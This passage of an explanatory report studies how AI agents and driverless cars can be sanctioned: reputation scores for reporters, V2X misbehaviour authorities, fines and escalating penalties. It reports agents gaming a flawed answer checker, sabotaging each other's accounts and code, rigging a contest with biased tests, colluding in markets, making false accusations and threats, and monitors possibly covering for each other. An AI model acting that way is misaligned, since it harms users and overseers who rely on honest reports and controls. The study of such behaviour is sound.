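If the agent continues like this, its score settles at 0.5 under RepVote but falls towards zero under EscRepVote. After three false reports, an agent needs six true ones to return to a score of 2/3 under RepVote, and 36 under EscRepVote.

The scores also limit what a persistent accuser can do alone. The rival that reports the same innocent agent in all 15 rounds and never files a true report triggers 15 checks under Checked, six under RepVote and four under EscRepVote (in rounds 1, 3, 7 and 14). With the same 5% error rate, the chance that the platform removes the innocent agent is 54% under Checked, 26% under RepVote and 19% under EscRepVote.

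A penalty that keeps growing eventually hurts honest reporters too. An agent whose reports are right 99% of the time drops below 2/3 at its 33rd mistake, after about 3,300 reports. No agent in a 15-round simulation comes close to making that many reports, but a fleet of cars that pooled its reports under one score might do so within weeks. Letting old mistakes expire would help, though a saboteur could then wait for its record to clear.

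### How well the mechanisms worked

A good mechanism removes many agents that broke the rules and few that did not. Ye and Steinhardt tracked the removal rate for each group throughout each simulation and combined the two rates into a score. Removing agents at random scores 1, and always removing violators at three times the rate of compliant agents would score 3. They tested each mechanism in 12 settings, each pairing one of the three simulations with one of the four kinds of misaligned agent (one fine-tuned and three prompted).

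| Mechanism | Marketing, fine-tuned agents | Chatbots, fine-tuned agents | Fishery, fine-tuned agents | Lowest score in any of the 12 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

The researchers' best mechanism removed compliant agents at half the rate that Naive did when both had the same rate of rightful removal. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. It also used less computation than Checked in eight of them, because the platform doesn't check every report from an agent with a poor record.

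Backfire was best against agents instructed to use reports as a weapon, because these agents soon got themselves removed. It reached 6.83 against them in the chatbot simulation. Against fine-tuned agents in the same simulation, it did worse than removing agents at random. Platforms seldom know in advance which kind of agent they will face, which favours EscRepVote.

Small differences between these scores mean little. EscRepVote scored 2.76 in the marketing simulation with eight runs per setting, but 3.40 in a repeat with four. The tests also leave out some obvious attacks. An agent with a ruined score could return under a new name and start again at 2/3, and a saboteur could try to fool the verifier.

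Suspicion totals also count reports from different agents as separate evidence, which may be a mistake when the agents run on the same model. In one project described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents built on one model started work at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the program the same name. If copies of a model misread a situation in the same way, ten reports from them may be hardly better evidence than one.

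Agents also have to decide whether to believe a report that may be false. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could catch the liar by comparing reports, but nobody had told it that any scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy fell to about 62% with Claude Sonnet models but stayed near 85% with the more capable Mythos 5.

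Requiring a vote to remove an agent doesn't prevent misuse if the voters believe whatever they hear. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes a 16-day simulation by the start-up Emergence. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. The company ran and publicised the simulation itself, so this is at best an illustration of what can go wrong.

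### Retaliation without a rule-breaker

Agents can also start punishing each other when nobody has done anything wrong. In a third experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a Claude model access to one program on a shared machine. It told each copy to rewrite the program in a different programming language and did not mention the other copies. The program could end up in only one language, so the instructions conflicted.

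With every model Anthropic tested, the agents quickly mistook each other's work for deliberate obstruction. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down the others' programs, and disguised their code as someone else's. Anthropic carried out 120 four-hour runs per model.

The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or were still unsettled after four hours. In some runs, all but one of the agents gave up.

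Anthropic attributes the worst escalation to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failing to consider what the other agents were trying to do. In the runs that ended well, agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Many then apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. More skilled agents were not always gentler. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, an agent won by force and only later reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce.

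Tit-for-tat can also turn one mistake into a cycle of retaliation, but it only withholds cooperation. These agents could make each response harsher than the last, because the experiment set no limit on sanctions and an agent with full control of a machine can lock everyone else out. Whatever the agents believed about each other, the lockouts could not have happened if no agent had been able to change another's account.

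A truce between agents may not be what their users want either. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the program performed best. In one run, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two gave up on their instructions. The instructions conflicted, so the agents could not have followed all of them, but a user would normally want to be asked before an agent abandoned theirs.

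Fear of retaliation can also keep agents from reporting real offences, much as it discouraged punishment in Nikiforakis's experiments. Ye and Steinhardt's platform protected reporters by keeping their names secret, but this also meant that an accused agent couldn't point out that its accuser was a competitor. In rare cases, misaligned agents still used private messages to threaten competitors or to recruit others to file reports.

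### Catching cheats without being able to stop them

*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents could expose misconduct but not punish it. Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents could talk to each other and read each other's accepted solutions. Their instructions forbade cheating, but the first accepted answer to a problem closed it to everyone else, so agents had a strong incentive to be quick.

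The agents had solved 37 problems honestly when one of them found a flaw in the software that checked their answers. The trick spread in about 27 minutes, and cheats claimed all of the remaining 34 problems. About 9% of the agents cheated from the start, and another 5% joined them after following the rules. About 24% became whistleblowers, and 62% never noticed.

Without being told to, the whistleblowers examined suspicious answers, warned other agents, filed complaints and proposed fixes to the checking software. Some argued that the cheaters should lose their credit. But they could not withdraw an answer, reopen a problem or block another agent, and nobody was reading the complaints as they came in.

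The lack of consequences seems to have encouraged more cheating. One agent that had watched others cheat unpunished concluded that the warning in its prompt "now appears to be a bluff" (The Next Web, *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*).

Disapproval without a sanction also had a limited effect in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), which tested 420 teams of agents running seven models. When a peer stayed silent, 62.9% of the agents cheated, compared with 55.7% when the peer posted an honest message. Two thirds of that drop came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose cheating rate fell from 78.3% to 45.0%. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated and never opened the message, while those running two Claude models never cheated.

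Ye and Steinhardt's Naive rule would have let DeepMind's whistleblowers remove cheats, but it would have let the cheats remove the whistleblowers just as easily. A majority vote would have left the decision to the 62% who had noticed nothing.

Reliability scores might have made matters worse, because every mechanism that uses them relies on a verifier, and in this case the software that checked the answers was at fault. If the same software had judged the complaints, it would have rejected them. EscRepVote would then have lowered a new agent's score from 0.67 to 0.33 after its first accurate complaint and to 0.17 after its second, and Backfire would have removed the whistleblowers outright. A platform therefore needs a way to review complaints about the verifier without relying on it.

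The Indian Express article *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* reports that the DeepMind researchers propose graduated sanctions, which start mildly and get harsher for repeat offenders, and rules that the agents help to make. The researchers also want agents to have open, monitored communication channels, because banning communication may drive agents to hidden ones. A mild first step here might have been to suspend credit for a disputed answer until a person had looked at it. That would have removed the reward for being first without excluding any agent, and an honest agent could have got its credit back.

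DeepMind's experiment is a single case study with one model, so the 24% is weak evidence of how many agents would speak up elsewhere. AI monitors may even cover for each other. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) discusses research that raises this concern and critics' view that the experiment's design may explain the result.

### Removing an agent that people depend on

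Ye and Steinhardt's simulated users hardly suffer when the platform removes a compliant agent, because they can vote for another post or another chatbot. A hospital that loses its power controller can't switch to another one like this, whether or not the accusation against the controller was true.

As with the learning agents' sensor errors, mistakes make up a larger share of sanctions when offenders are rare. Suppose a mechanism removes 90% of offenders and 10% of compliant agents. In a group of 1,000 agents, half of them offenders as in Ye and Steinhardt's populations, it removes 450 offenders and 50 compliant agents. If only 10 of the 1,000 are offenders, it removes nine offenders and 99 compliant agents. Halving the rate of wrongful removal, as the best mechanism did, would still mean removing about 50 compliant agents along with the nine offenders.

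Whether such a mechanism does more good than harm depends on what the agents do. Let p be the probability that an accused agent really is an offender, H the harm it would do if it were an offender and stayed connected, and D the harm from disconnecting it. Removal lowers the expected harm only if

p × H > D.

With nine rightful removals and about 50 wrongful ones, the share that are rightful (p) is about 15%, so the harm from leaving a faulty controller connected (H) must be at least 6.5 times the harm from disconnecting a controller (D). A faulty controller that might burn down a substation could meet this condition, but one that occasionally takes more than its share of power would not if disconnecting it could black out a hospital.

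Disconnecting the wrong controller may do very little harm if a backup can take over within a second. But if the backup runs the same software, whatever led other agents to report the original may lead them to report the backup too.

Attackers could also make use of false reports. Someone who cannot break into a well-protected controller might still get it disconnected by corrupting a few of the agents that report on it. The reporting system therefore has to be at least as secure as the equipment it can switch off.

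Delaying a sanction can also be dangerous. In DeepMind's experiment, the cheating spread in less than half an hour, which may be too fast for a person to investigate every complaint before acting. A compromise is to restrict an accused agent immediately and remove it only after a proper check. A robotaxi company could let a suspect car finish its trip at a lower speed and then give it no more passengers. Cutting the car's connection on a motorway could leave it stationary in a traffic lane. Telling other cars to ignore its messages, as an authority does when it revokes a vehicle's security certificate, could make them miss a genuine warning about ice ahead.

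Some faults are too dangerous for a gradual response. If a car is steering towards pedestrians, the company has to stop it at once, even on uncertain evidence. Engineers therefore need to decide beforehand what each machine should do when someone shuts it out. A car can usually pull over, but a ventilator has to keep the patient breathing until a nurse arrives.

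## Can an institution punish in the agents' place?

If a driver bullies a robotaxi into backing off a bridge, the robotaxi can send its camera recording to an authority instead of punishing the driver on the spot. The authority examines the recording, hears the driver's account and, if the driver broke the rule, fines the driver some weeks later. By then the two cars are far apart, so the sanction cannot hurt the robotaxi's passengers or the people queuing behind it.

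The agents only observe and report, while an institution judges and punishes. A car acting alone can safely impose little more than a short delay, and it rarely meets the same offender again. An institution can impose a large fine without putting anyone on the road at risk, and it can gather evidence from every car the offender meets.

### How large must the fine be?

Suppose a driver gains G by pushing in and then has to pay a fine F with probability p. A driver who cares only about money will give way if

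p × F > G.

If the time saved is worth $0.50 and the authority catches 1% of offences, the fine must be more than $50. If it catches 10%, anything over $5 is enough. Under the formula, these two policies deter equally well, but drivers who have never paid a fine may ignore a 1-in-100 chance of one, so better detection probably deters more than the formula predicts.

False reports weaken deterrence, because drivers who obey the rule then risk a fine as well. If q is the probability that the authority wrongly fines a driver who gave way, only the difference between the two probabilities deters:

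(p − q) × F > G.

The table keeps the gain at $0.50 and the detection rate at 1%.

| Chance of a wrongful fine per encounter (q) | Fine must exceed | Average loss to an innocent driver per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50 | $0 |
| 0.2% | $62.50 | $0.13 |
| 0.5% | $100 | $0.50 |
| 0.9% | $500 | $4.50 |
| 1% | No fine is large enough | – |

If innocent drivers are wrongly fined in 0.5% of encounters, they lose as much per encounter, on average, as an offender gains by pushing in. Stricter standards of evidence can help even if they let more offenders go. If requiring a second witness cuts detection from 1% to 0.6% but almost eliminates wrongful fines, the fine needed to deter offenders falls from $100 to about $83.

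### Catching cars that send false messages

Engineers have worked out such an institution in most detail for vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication, in which cars exchange messages by radio. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes a design developed with the US Department of Transportation. Each car broadcasts its position, speed and recent path up to ten times a second, and nearby cars use these messages to warn their drivers of a likely collision. Every message carries a digital signature and a certificate showing that it comes from an approved device.

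A message with a valid signature can still be false. In one of Brecht and colleagues' examples, a car reports its position as three metres to the left of its true position, which sets off warnings in oncoming cars. A European standard, ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026), sorts the checks that a receiving car can make into five classes. The examples in the table are only illustrations.

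| Class | What the message conflicts with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic plausibility | A car claims to be travelling at 900 km/h |
| 2 | The sender's earlier messages of the same type | A car jumps 200 metres in a tenth of a second |
| 3 | The receiver's map or other local knowledge | A car claims to be driving through a building |
| 4 | The receiver's own sensors | The camera shows an empty road where the car should be |
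| 5 | Other types of message from the sender, or messages from other cars | Two cars claim to be in the same place |

Some false messages are much easier to detect than others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) tests a detector on several kinds, including random positions, positions shifted by a constant distance, and accurate messages sent late. A car that sends random positions appears to jump around, so a receiver can detect the problem by comparing the car's messages with its earlier ones. A constant shift keeps the messages consistent with one another, so a receiver may need a map, a camera or another car's messages to notice it.

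In outline, a report leads to a sanction in four steps:

1. The receiving car stores the suspicious messages, with its own sensor readings if they matter. It signs and encrypts a report and sends it when it next has a suitable connection, perhaps at a charging point or at home.
2. A misbehaviour authority compares reports from different cars. Cars change certificates often, for example every five minutes, so that nobody can track them. The authority therefore has to ask separate organisations whether two suspicious certificates belong to the same device, and they can answer yes or no without identifying the owner.
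3. If the authority confirms the misbehaviour, it publishes two numbers on a revocation list. From these, any car can calculate the identifiers in the offender's current and future certificates, but not in its past ones, so the list does not expose the owner's earlier journeys.
4. Cars that have the list reject the offender's messages, and the system refuses to issue it new certificates.

A report must include the original signed messages, so the accused car's operator cannot easily deny that the car sent them. A malicious reporter cannot forge another car's signature, which makes some false accusations harder than on Ye and Steinhardt's platform, but it can still lie about what its own camera saw. It would be difficult to keep reliability scores for reporters here, as in the previous section, because ETSI requires that the authority be unable to link a car's short-term certificates to its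 long-term identity.

Much of this institution is unfinished. ETSI's standard specifies how to send a report, but the European Union's certificate policy leaves its requirements for misbehaviour reporting to a later release. In 2017, the US government proposed requiring V2X equipment in new cars, but it withdrew the proposal in 2023.

### When other cars ignore a revoked car

A revoked car can still drive, but other cars ignore its messages. Suppose the authority revokes a car because its positioning is faulty, and the car later brakes hard just beyond the crest of a hill. The cars behind discard its warning and react only when the car comes into view. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), they travel another 30 metres for each second of warning they lose.

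Brecht and colleagues cite a risk assessment that concluded that even an attack that wrongly revoked many cars would pose no direct risk to life. The assessment assumed that the messages only warn drivers, so losing them would leave everyone about as safe as if the system had never existed. That assumption fails if cars use the messages to brake automatically or follow each other closely. It may also fail if drivers rely on the warnings and pay less attention to the road.

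The opposite danger is that cars keep trusting an offender for too long. Cars can pass the revocation list to one another as they drive past, and in a simulation that Brecht and colleagues cite, a list from one roadside transmitter took a few hours to cover the Zurich area. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) points out that a car can enter and leave the radio range of a compromised car before the list arrives. The list may also outgrow the available memory, because the design guarantees room for only 10,000 entries in each car but is meant to serve 300 million vehicles.

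Europe has relied less on revocation lists. *A Transparent Distributed Ledger-based Certificate Revocation Scheme for VANETs* (2020) reports that the lists in European standards at the time covered only the authorities that issue certificates, not ordinary vehicles. ISO/TC 204's *ITS cybersecurity controls* describes European systems as relying on certificates that expire quickly. An authority can then exclude a car by refusing to renew its certificates, without having to get a list to every other car, but the offender remains trusted until its existing certificates expire.

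Mistakes are also hard to correct. In Brecht and colleagues' design, nobody can undo a revocation. The owner has to have the device wiped and set up again as if it were new, and until then other cars keep rejecting its messages, even if the revocation was a mistake.

Milder responses exist. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024), a white paper from an industry association, lists several:

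- doing nothing, if other cars can easily filter out the error
- updating the faulty software or hardware
- pausing the issue of new certificates
- revoking some or all of the existing ones

The association acknowledges that nobody has specified which response fits which offence, and that inconsistent treatment could seem unfair. Another proposal, *CATS* (2025), includes a trust level in each certificate and replaces the certificates when that level changes, so other cars can see how far to trust the sender.

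In *IPEK* (2026), the authority revokes a car's certificates only after its trust score has stayed below a threshold for several rounds in a row. If bad luck pushed an honest car below the threshold in 5% of rounds, independently each time, the chance of three such rounds in a row would be 1 in 8,000. But a group of malicious reporters could keep accusing an honest car for three rounds, and waiting also lets a dangerous car keep its certificates for longer.

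It is hard to say how cautious the authority should be, because researchers usually test detectors on recorded messages. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) notes that such tests do not show how a false message would change how the receiving cars move. They can measure how often a detector is wrong, but not how many crashes its mistakes would cause.

None of this would punish the driver who forced their way across the bridge. ETSI and 5GAA define misbehaviour mainly in terms of the messages a car sends. A car that forces another to give way while broadcasting its true position and speed has done nothing wrong under this system. Its signed messages would be good evidence of what happened, but the designers deliberately made them hard to trace to an owner.

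A proposal in *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service* (2022) comes closer to punishing discourtesy. A detector could flag a car that repeatedly declines other cars' radio requests to make room, for instance within five seconds or whenever the requests come from a particular car. But a car may refuse because it has no safe gap to offer, so an authority that punished every repeated refusal would push cars towards accepting requests they should decline.

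### Letting drivers set the fine

*Effective Policies and Social Norms in the Presence of Driverless Cars* (Cabrales, Kendall and Sánchez, 2019) tested whether it matters who decides the size of a fine. The experiment had 326 participants in groups of 8 to 12. In each of about 20 rounds, they chose to drive Fast, drive Slow or let the car drive itself (Auto). Driving earned them £28, £14 or £7 if they avoided an accident, and nothing if they had one. At the end, the researchers paid each participant for one round chosen at random.

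A driver's chance of an accident depended on their own choice and the group's average speed, counting Fast as 2, Slow as 1 and Auto as 0.5. The chance was 0.35 times that average for a Fast driver, 0.30 times for a Slow driver, and zero for an Auto driver. The table shows what each choice earns on average, ignoring the small effect of a driver's own choice on the group's average speed.

| What the others choose | Fast earns | Slow earns | Auto earns |
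|---|---|---|---|
| All Slow | £18.20 | £9.80 | £7 |
| Half Fast, half Auto | £15.75 | £8.75 | £7 |
| All Fast | £8.40 | £5.60 | £7 |

Driving Fast earns the most in every row, but a group earns less when everyone drives Fast than when everyone drives Slow. The choice between the two is therefore a social dilemma.

Each group played under one of four policies. The control groups played the game as described. In the framing groups, the researchers renamed Fast to "Reckless" and Auto to "Safe". In the fixed-fine groups, each Fast driver who avoided an accident had a 25% chance of paying £4. The last policy kept the 25% chance, but participants set the fine by choosing whether to pay £1 each into a fund in each round. Every contribution raised that round's fine by £2.50.

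| Policy | Fast | Slow | Auto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 46.7% | 19.7% | 33.6% |
| Framing | 46.0% | 21.0% | 33.0% |
| Fixed fine | 48.7% | 20.8% | 30.5% |
| Fine set by participants | 44.5% | 23.7% | 31.8% |

Only the fine participants set themselves changed the pattern of choices significantly. Cabrales and colleagues think it turned careful driving into a social norm, because participants knew their peers might punish them and felt responsible for solving the problem. Participants' guesses about each other partly support this. They correctly expected less fast driving under the fine they set than in the control groups, but expected more with the fixed fine and the new labels.

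The deterrence formula gives a simpler reason why the fixed fine failed, which is that it was too small. At the control groups' average speed of about 1.3, driving Fast earned roughly £6.70 more than driving Slow. The expected fine was only about 55p, because Fast drivers were fined only by chance, and only if they had avoided an accident. The fixed fine would have had to be about £49 to make Fast no better than Slow on average.

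The fine that participants set could exceed £4 once two of them contributed, so the policies may have differed in the size of the fine as well as in who chose it. But even if everyone in a 12-person group had contributed, the fine would have been £30 and its expected value about £4, still less than the gain from driving Fast. Any effect must therefore have come from something other than average earnings, such as dislike of risk or of other people's disapproval.

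The effect was small. Fast choices fell by about two percentage points, and the statistical test probably overstates the certainty of this drop because it treats thousands of choices by the same people as independent. Average speed and average earnings did not change. As fast driving became less common, some participants who would have chosen Auto seem to have switched to Slow, because the road had become safer for them.

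### A ladder of penalties for software agents

An institution can also make its penalties harsher with each offence. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, built such an institution for language-model agents that run competing firms. Two firms sell the same two products and decide each round how much of each to make. The more they make, the lower the price. Each firm can make one of the products more cheaply than its rival can, so they can collude without communicating if each leaves the other product to its rival.

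The gain from collusion can be calculated from the prices and costs in an earlier study that the researchers set out to replicate. Each firm earns about 1,444 a round if both compete and 1,800 if they divide the market perfectly, in which case buyers pay 70 per unit instead of about 63. The expected penalty must be at least the difference, 356 per firm per round, to deter collusion.

The institution consists of two ordinary programs and a public rulebook. One program checks the market for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating each product. The other applies the rulebook's penalties, which escalate from a warning to fines to suspension from the market for a few rounds. Fines rise from 35% to 75% and then 100% of the firm's profit in that round, with a minimum of $200. Firms that compete again for two rounds can earn credits that reduce their fines.

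With profits of 1,800, the lowest fine is 630, so it deters only if the chance of paying it is at least 56%. The highest fine deters if that chance is at least 20%. These figures assume perfect collusion and leave out the threat of suspension.

The researchers ran 90 markets under each of three conditions: this institution, no rules, and a written ban on collusion in the agents' instructions. They used three models and every pairing of them.

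| Condition | Strong or severe collusion | Severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 71% | 50% |
| Written ban | 69% | 44% |
| Escalating penalties | 24% | 6% |

A ban without penalties made little difference, and with GPT-5 Mini, collusion was worse under the ban than without rules. Escalating penalties reduced collusion with every model and pairing. Ng and Shen adapted these penalties to a market of traders and found a much smaller benefit, although they ran their version only once.

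The agents may have been responding to more than the size of the penalties. Every round, the institution also told them which behaviour it was monitoring, whether they were under review and how to recover. The researchers measured collusion with much the same statistics that triggered the penalties, so an agent could have learned to keep those statistics low while still restricting output. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recognise this risk. Combined profits did fall by 16%, but part of that fall came from the fines themselves.

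The ladder rarely suspended an agent, which is an advantage where people depend on the agents. Over the 90 markets, the institution issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. It turned down another 244 requests for suspension because the evidence of collusion had not lasted long enough. If these agents had been running a power network, the network would rarely have had to operate without one of them.

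### Sanctions for the company behind the car

A driverless car has no driver to fine, so road authorities have turned to holding the companies responsible. Since July 2026, California's Assembly Bill 1777 has let police issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The notice gives the state's Department of Motor Vehicles a record of the car's offences, but is not itself a fine. The department can restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permits.

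The department has used these powers to different degrees. In October 2023, it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. Three weeks earlier, a human-driven car had thrown a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and dragged her about six metres. The freeway ban on Waymo was milder because its cars could still carry passengers on other roads.

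The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company legally responsible for how its approved self-driving system behaves. Regulators will be able to fine the company, order it to correct a fault or make up for harm it has caused, and suspend or withdraw the system's approval. Much of the act depends on further regulations, and in 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the act fully in the second half of 2027.

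A human who bullies a robotaxi still has to face the ordinary traffic courts. The robotaxi's cameras could make such offences much easier to prove, but the company would then be both witness and injured party, and a number plate does not show who was driving.

Fining the company avoids the main hazard of exclusion, because the fleet keeps running while the company pays. Likewise, a hospital's power controller keeps running if the authority fines its supplier. An authority can therefore fine offences too minor to justify disconnecting a controller, and it can refund the money if it was wrong. A company can also correct the same fault in all its cars with one software update, whereas an authority has to deter human drivers one by one.

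Starting with small fines and raising them for repeated offences gives the company time to find the fault and limits the harm if the authority makes a mistake early on. But a fine that arrives after weeks of investigation doesn't stop a car that is running red lights today, so authorities still need the power to take a dangerous fleet off the road immediately.

Small discourtesies are harder to deter. Edging into a gap may not break any law, and police rarely see it. If the gain is $0.50 and the authority catches one case in 10,000, the fine has to exceed $5,000, which few courts would accept for saving a few seconds. An authority could collect much more evidence from other cars, but it would then have to judge thousands of trivial disputes, and by the formula with false reports, errors would quickly undo the benefit.

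Companies may also decide that fines are worth paying. Suppose a company's 1,000 robotaxis each push in 20 times a day, gaining $0.50 each time, and the authority catches 1% of these offences. The company gains $10,000 a day and receives 200 fines. If each fine is $40, it pays $8,000 and still makes $2,000 a day. Some agents in Bracale Syrnikov's markets also kept colluding despite an average of almost five fines per market.

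Fines that take a share of profits are harder to absorb, but a young robotaxi company may have no profits to take. Taking a share of revenue or limiting fleet size after repeated offences would avoid that problem. If the penalties are too low, a company that programs its cars to give way loses time on every trip to a rival that pays the fines and keeps pushing in.

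## Who would build an agent that cooperates at its own expense?

A designer who can't rely on punishment could instead build a car that gives way because its software puts weight on other people's time. Psychologists use the term social value orientation for the weight a person gives to other people's outcomes compared with their own. Engineers have borrowed the idea and can set this weight to any value in a machine's software. But a company that sets it high may sell a car that loses time to its rivals' cars, so the choice also depends on buyers, competitors and regulators.

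### Weighing other people's rewards

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, write an agent's utility, the quantity it tries to maximise, as

U = cos φ × (own reward) + sin φ × (the other's reward).

The angle φ sets the balance between the two rewards.

| Orientation | φ | Weight on own reward | Weight on the other's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | 0 | 1 |
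| Prosocial | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Egoistic | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| Competitive | −45° | 0.71 | −0.71 |

Psychologists usually reserve the word "prosocial" for angles near 45°, but any agent with an angle above 0° gives some weight to the other agent's reward.

In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, an agent facing a cooperator can cooperate, which gives each of them 3 points, or defect, which gives it 5 and the other 0. It cooperates if 3 cos φ + 3 sin φ is at least 5 cos φ, which is true when φ is about 34° or more. Facing a defector, it cooperates if 5 sin φ is at least cos φ + sin φ, which is true from about 14°. An agent with an angle above 34° therefore cooperates whatever the other does, without being threatened.

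An agent at 45° is also easy to exploit. It gives both players' points equal weight, so it prefers a total of 5 to a total of 2, even if the defector gets all 5.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) proposes giving learning agents a preference for fairness as well as altruism. This could help by leading agents to cooperate only with cooperators. Suppose an agent values the two players' total points minus 0.7 times the gap between their scores. Against a defector, cooperating is now worth 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 and defecting is worth 2, so the agent stops cooperating. Against a cooperator, cooperating is still worth 6 and defecting only 1.5, so it continues to cooperate.

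An agent that cares too much about fairness is dangerous in the game of chicken. If it multiplied the gap between the players' scores by more than 1.5, it would rather collide, which gives both players 0, than yield, which gives it 1 point and the bully 5. A designer would have to rule out the collision separately.

### Altruism in driving research

Schwarting and colleagues use the formula mainly to predict human drivers. Their software predicts the path a nearby driver would take at each of several angles, then picks the angle that best matches the driver's actual movements. A self-driving car waiting to turn across traffic could then go ahead if an oncoming driver seemed prosocial and was likely to slow down.

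They tested the method on 92 recorded merges on a US highway. In the baseline model, each driver treats the others as moving obstacles that keep to their lanes. Compared with that baseline, a model of interacting egoistic drivers reduced the squared prediction error by 5%. Using the best constant angle for each interaction reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle as the drivers moved reduced it by 25%. A 25% reduction in squared error reduces the typical error by only about 13%.

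Merging drivers appeared more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of, but this may reflect their situation more than their character, since their lane was about to end. In one recorded merge, the driver in the main lane looked egoistic at first, prosocial while dropping back to make room, and egoistic again after closing the gap. Because the angle changed this much in a few seconds, it partly describes the manoeuvre and not just the driver.

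*SocialDriveGen* (2025) raises two further objections. A single angle records only the ratio between the weights, so it cannot distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one who cares little about anybody, including themselves. Drivers also can't see where others are trying to go, so they can realistically consider only other people's safety and comfort.

Other researchers have trained simulated cars to be altruistic. *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (2021) distinguishes cooperation among self-driving cars from sympathy towards human drivers, and reports that altruistic cars made highway merging safer than egoistic cars did. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports fewer crashes and failed merges when cars had both traits. But vehicles in its simulator could not stop on the highway or the ramp, so every driver who failed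 to merge hit a barrier. Altruism would probably prevent fewer crashes on a road where drivers can stop and wait.

These designs don't rely on human goodwill. *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021) assumes that every human driver is egoistic and has the autonomous cars coordinate with each other and influence human drivers where necessary. In *RACE-SM* (2024), the reward for a car merging from a ramp uses angles between egoism and altruism.

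More recent work allows for mixed motives. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026), a study of congestion at a bottleneck, treats partly altruistic self-driving cars as more realistic than fully altruistic ones. In its version of the formula, the second weight applies to society's overall welfare. Self-driving cars can have any angle from 0° to 90°, while human drivers can be mildly competitive, with angles down to about −27°. The paper justifies the difference by describing the cars as controllable and cooperative, but this doesn't explain why a company would make them that way.

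### A game between two makers

Suppose two companies sell cars for the same roads, and each must decide whether its software will be selfish or prosocial. The table shows one company's yearly profit, in invented units.

| This maker's cars | Rival's cars are prosocial | Rival's cars are selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 6 | 2 |
| Selfish | 8 | 4 |

If only one company sells selfish cars, it wins customers because its rival's cars give way to them and they arrive sooner. If both companies sell selfish cars, neither has an advantage, and the extra congestion makes all cars less attractive. Each company earns 2 more by selling selfish cars, whatever its rival does, so both end up earning 4 instead of the 6 they would each earn if both sold cooperative cars.

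Buyers could change this by paying more for cars with prosocial software, as long as the premium adds more than 2 to the maker's profit. A regulator could do it with an expected fine of more than 2, or by requiring prosocial software from both companies. The companies might welcome this requirement, because each would earn 6 rather than 4.

If only one company commits to selling prosocial cars, its rival can still earn 8 by selling selfish ones. Each company's promise therefore has to be conditional on the other making the same promise, and both need a way to check that the other keeps it.

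Companies that compete repeatedly can sustain cooperation without a formal agreement. By the earlier formula, the threat to switch permanently to selfish software deters a rival if the discount factor is at least (8 − 6)/(8 − 4), or 0.5. Companies are better placed than individual drivers to carry out this threat, because they meet the same competitor every year and can test its cars. But the punishment would also make traffic worse for everyone else on the road.

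Companies that run fleets have another reason to be considerate, since their cars sometimes delay each other. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a car that defects against a cooperator gains 2 points and takes 3 from the other car. If a share x of the cars that a fleet meets are its own, and it treats all cars alike, the company gains 2 points from each such defection but loses an average of 3x. It would choose cooperation only if x exceeded two thirds, and few companies will ever have that much of a city's traffic.

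Prosocial cars could also favour one another. Suppose that a share x of all cars are prosocial, and use the prisoner's dilemma points to compare two policies:

| Prosocial cars' policy | Average for a prosocial car | Average for a selfish car |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with everyone | 3x | 1 + 4x |
| Cooperate only with prosocial cars | 1 + 2x | 1 |

Selfish cars always do better under the first policy, while prosocial cars do better under the second. The second policy requires cars to identify each other reliably, and makers of selfish cars would have an incentive to fake the signal. It also works only for courtesies that a car can safely refuse, such as opening a gap, because a car must brake to avoid a crash even when the other car is selfish.

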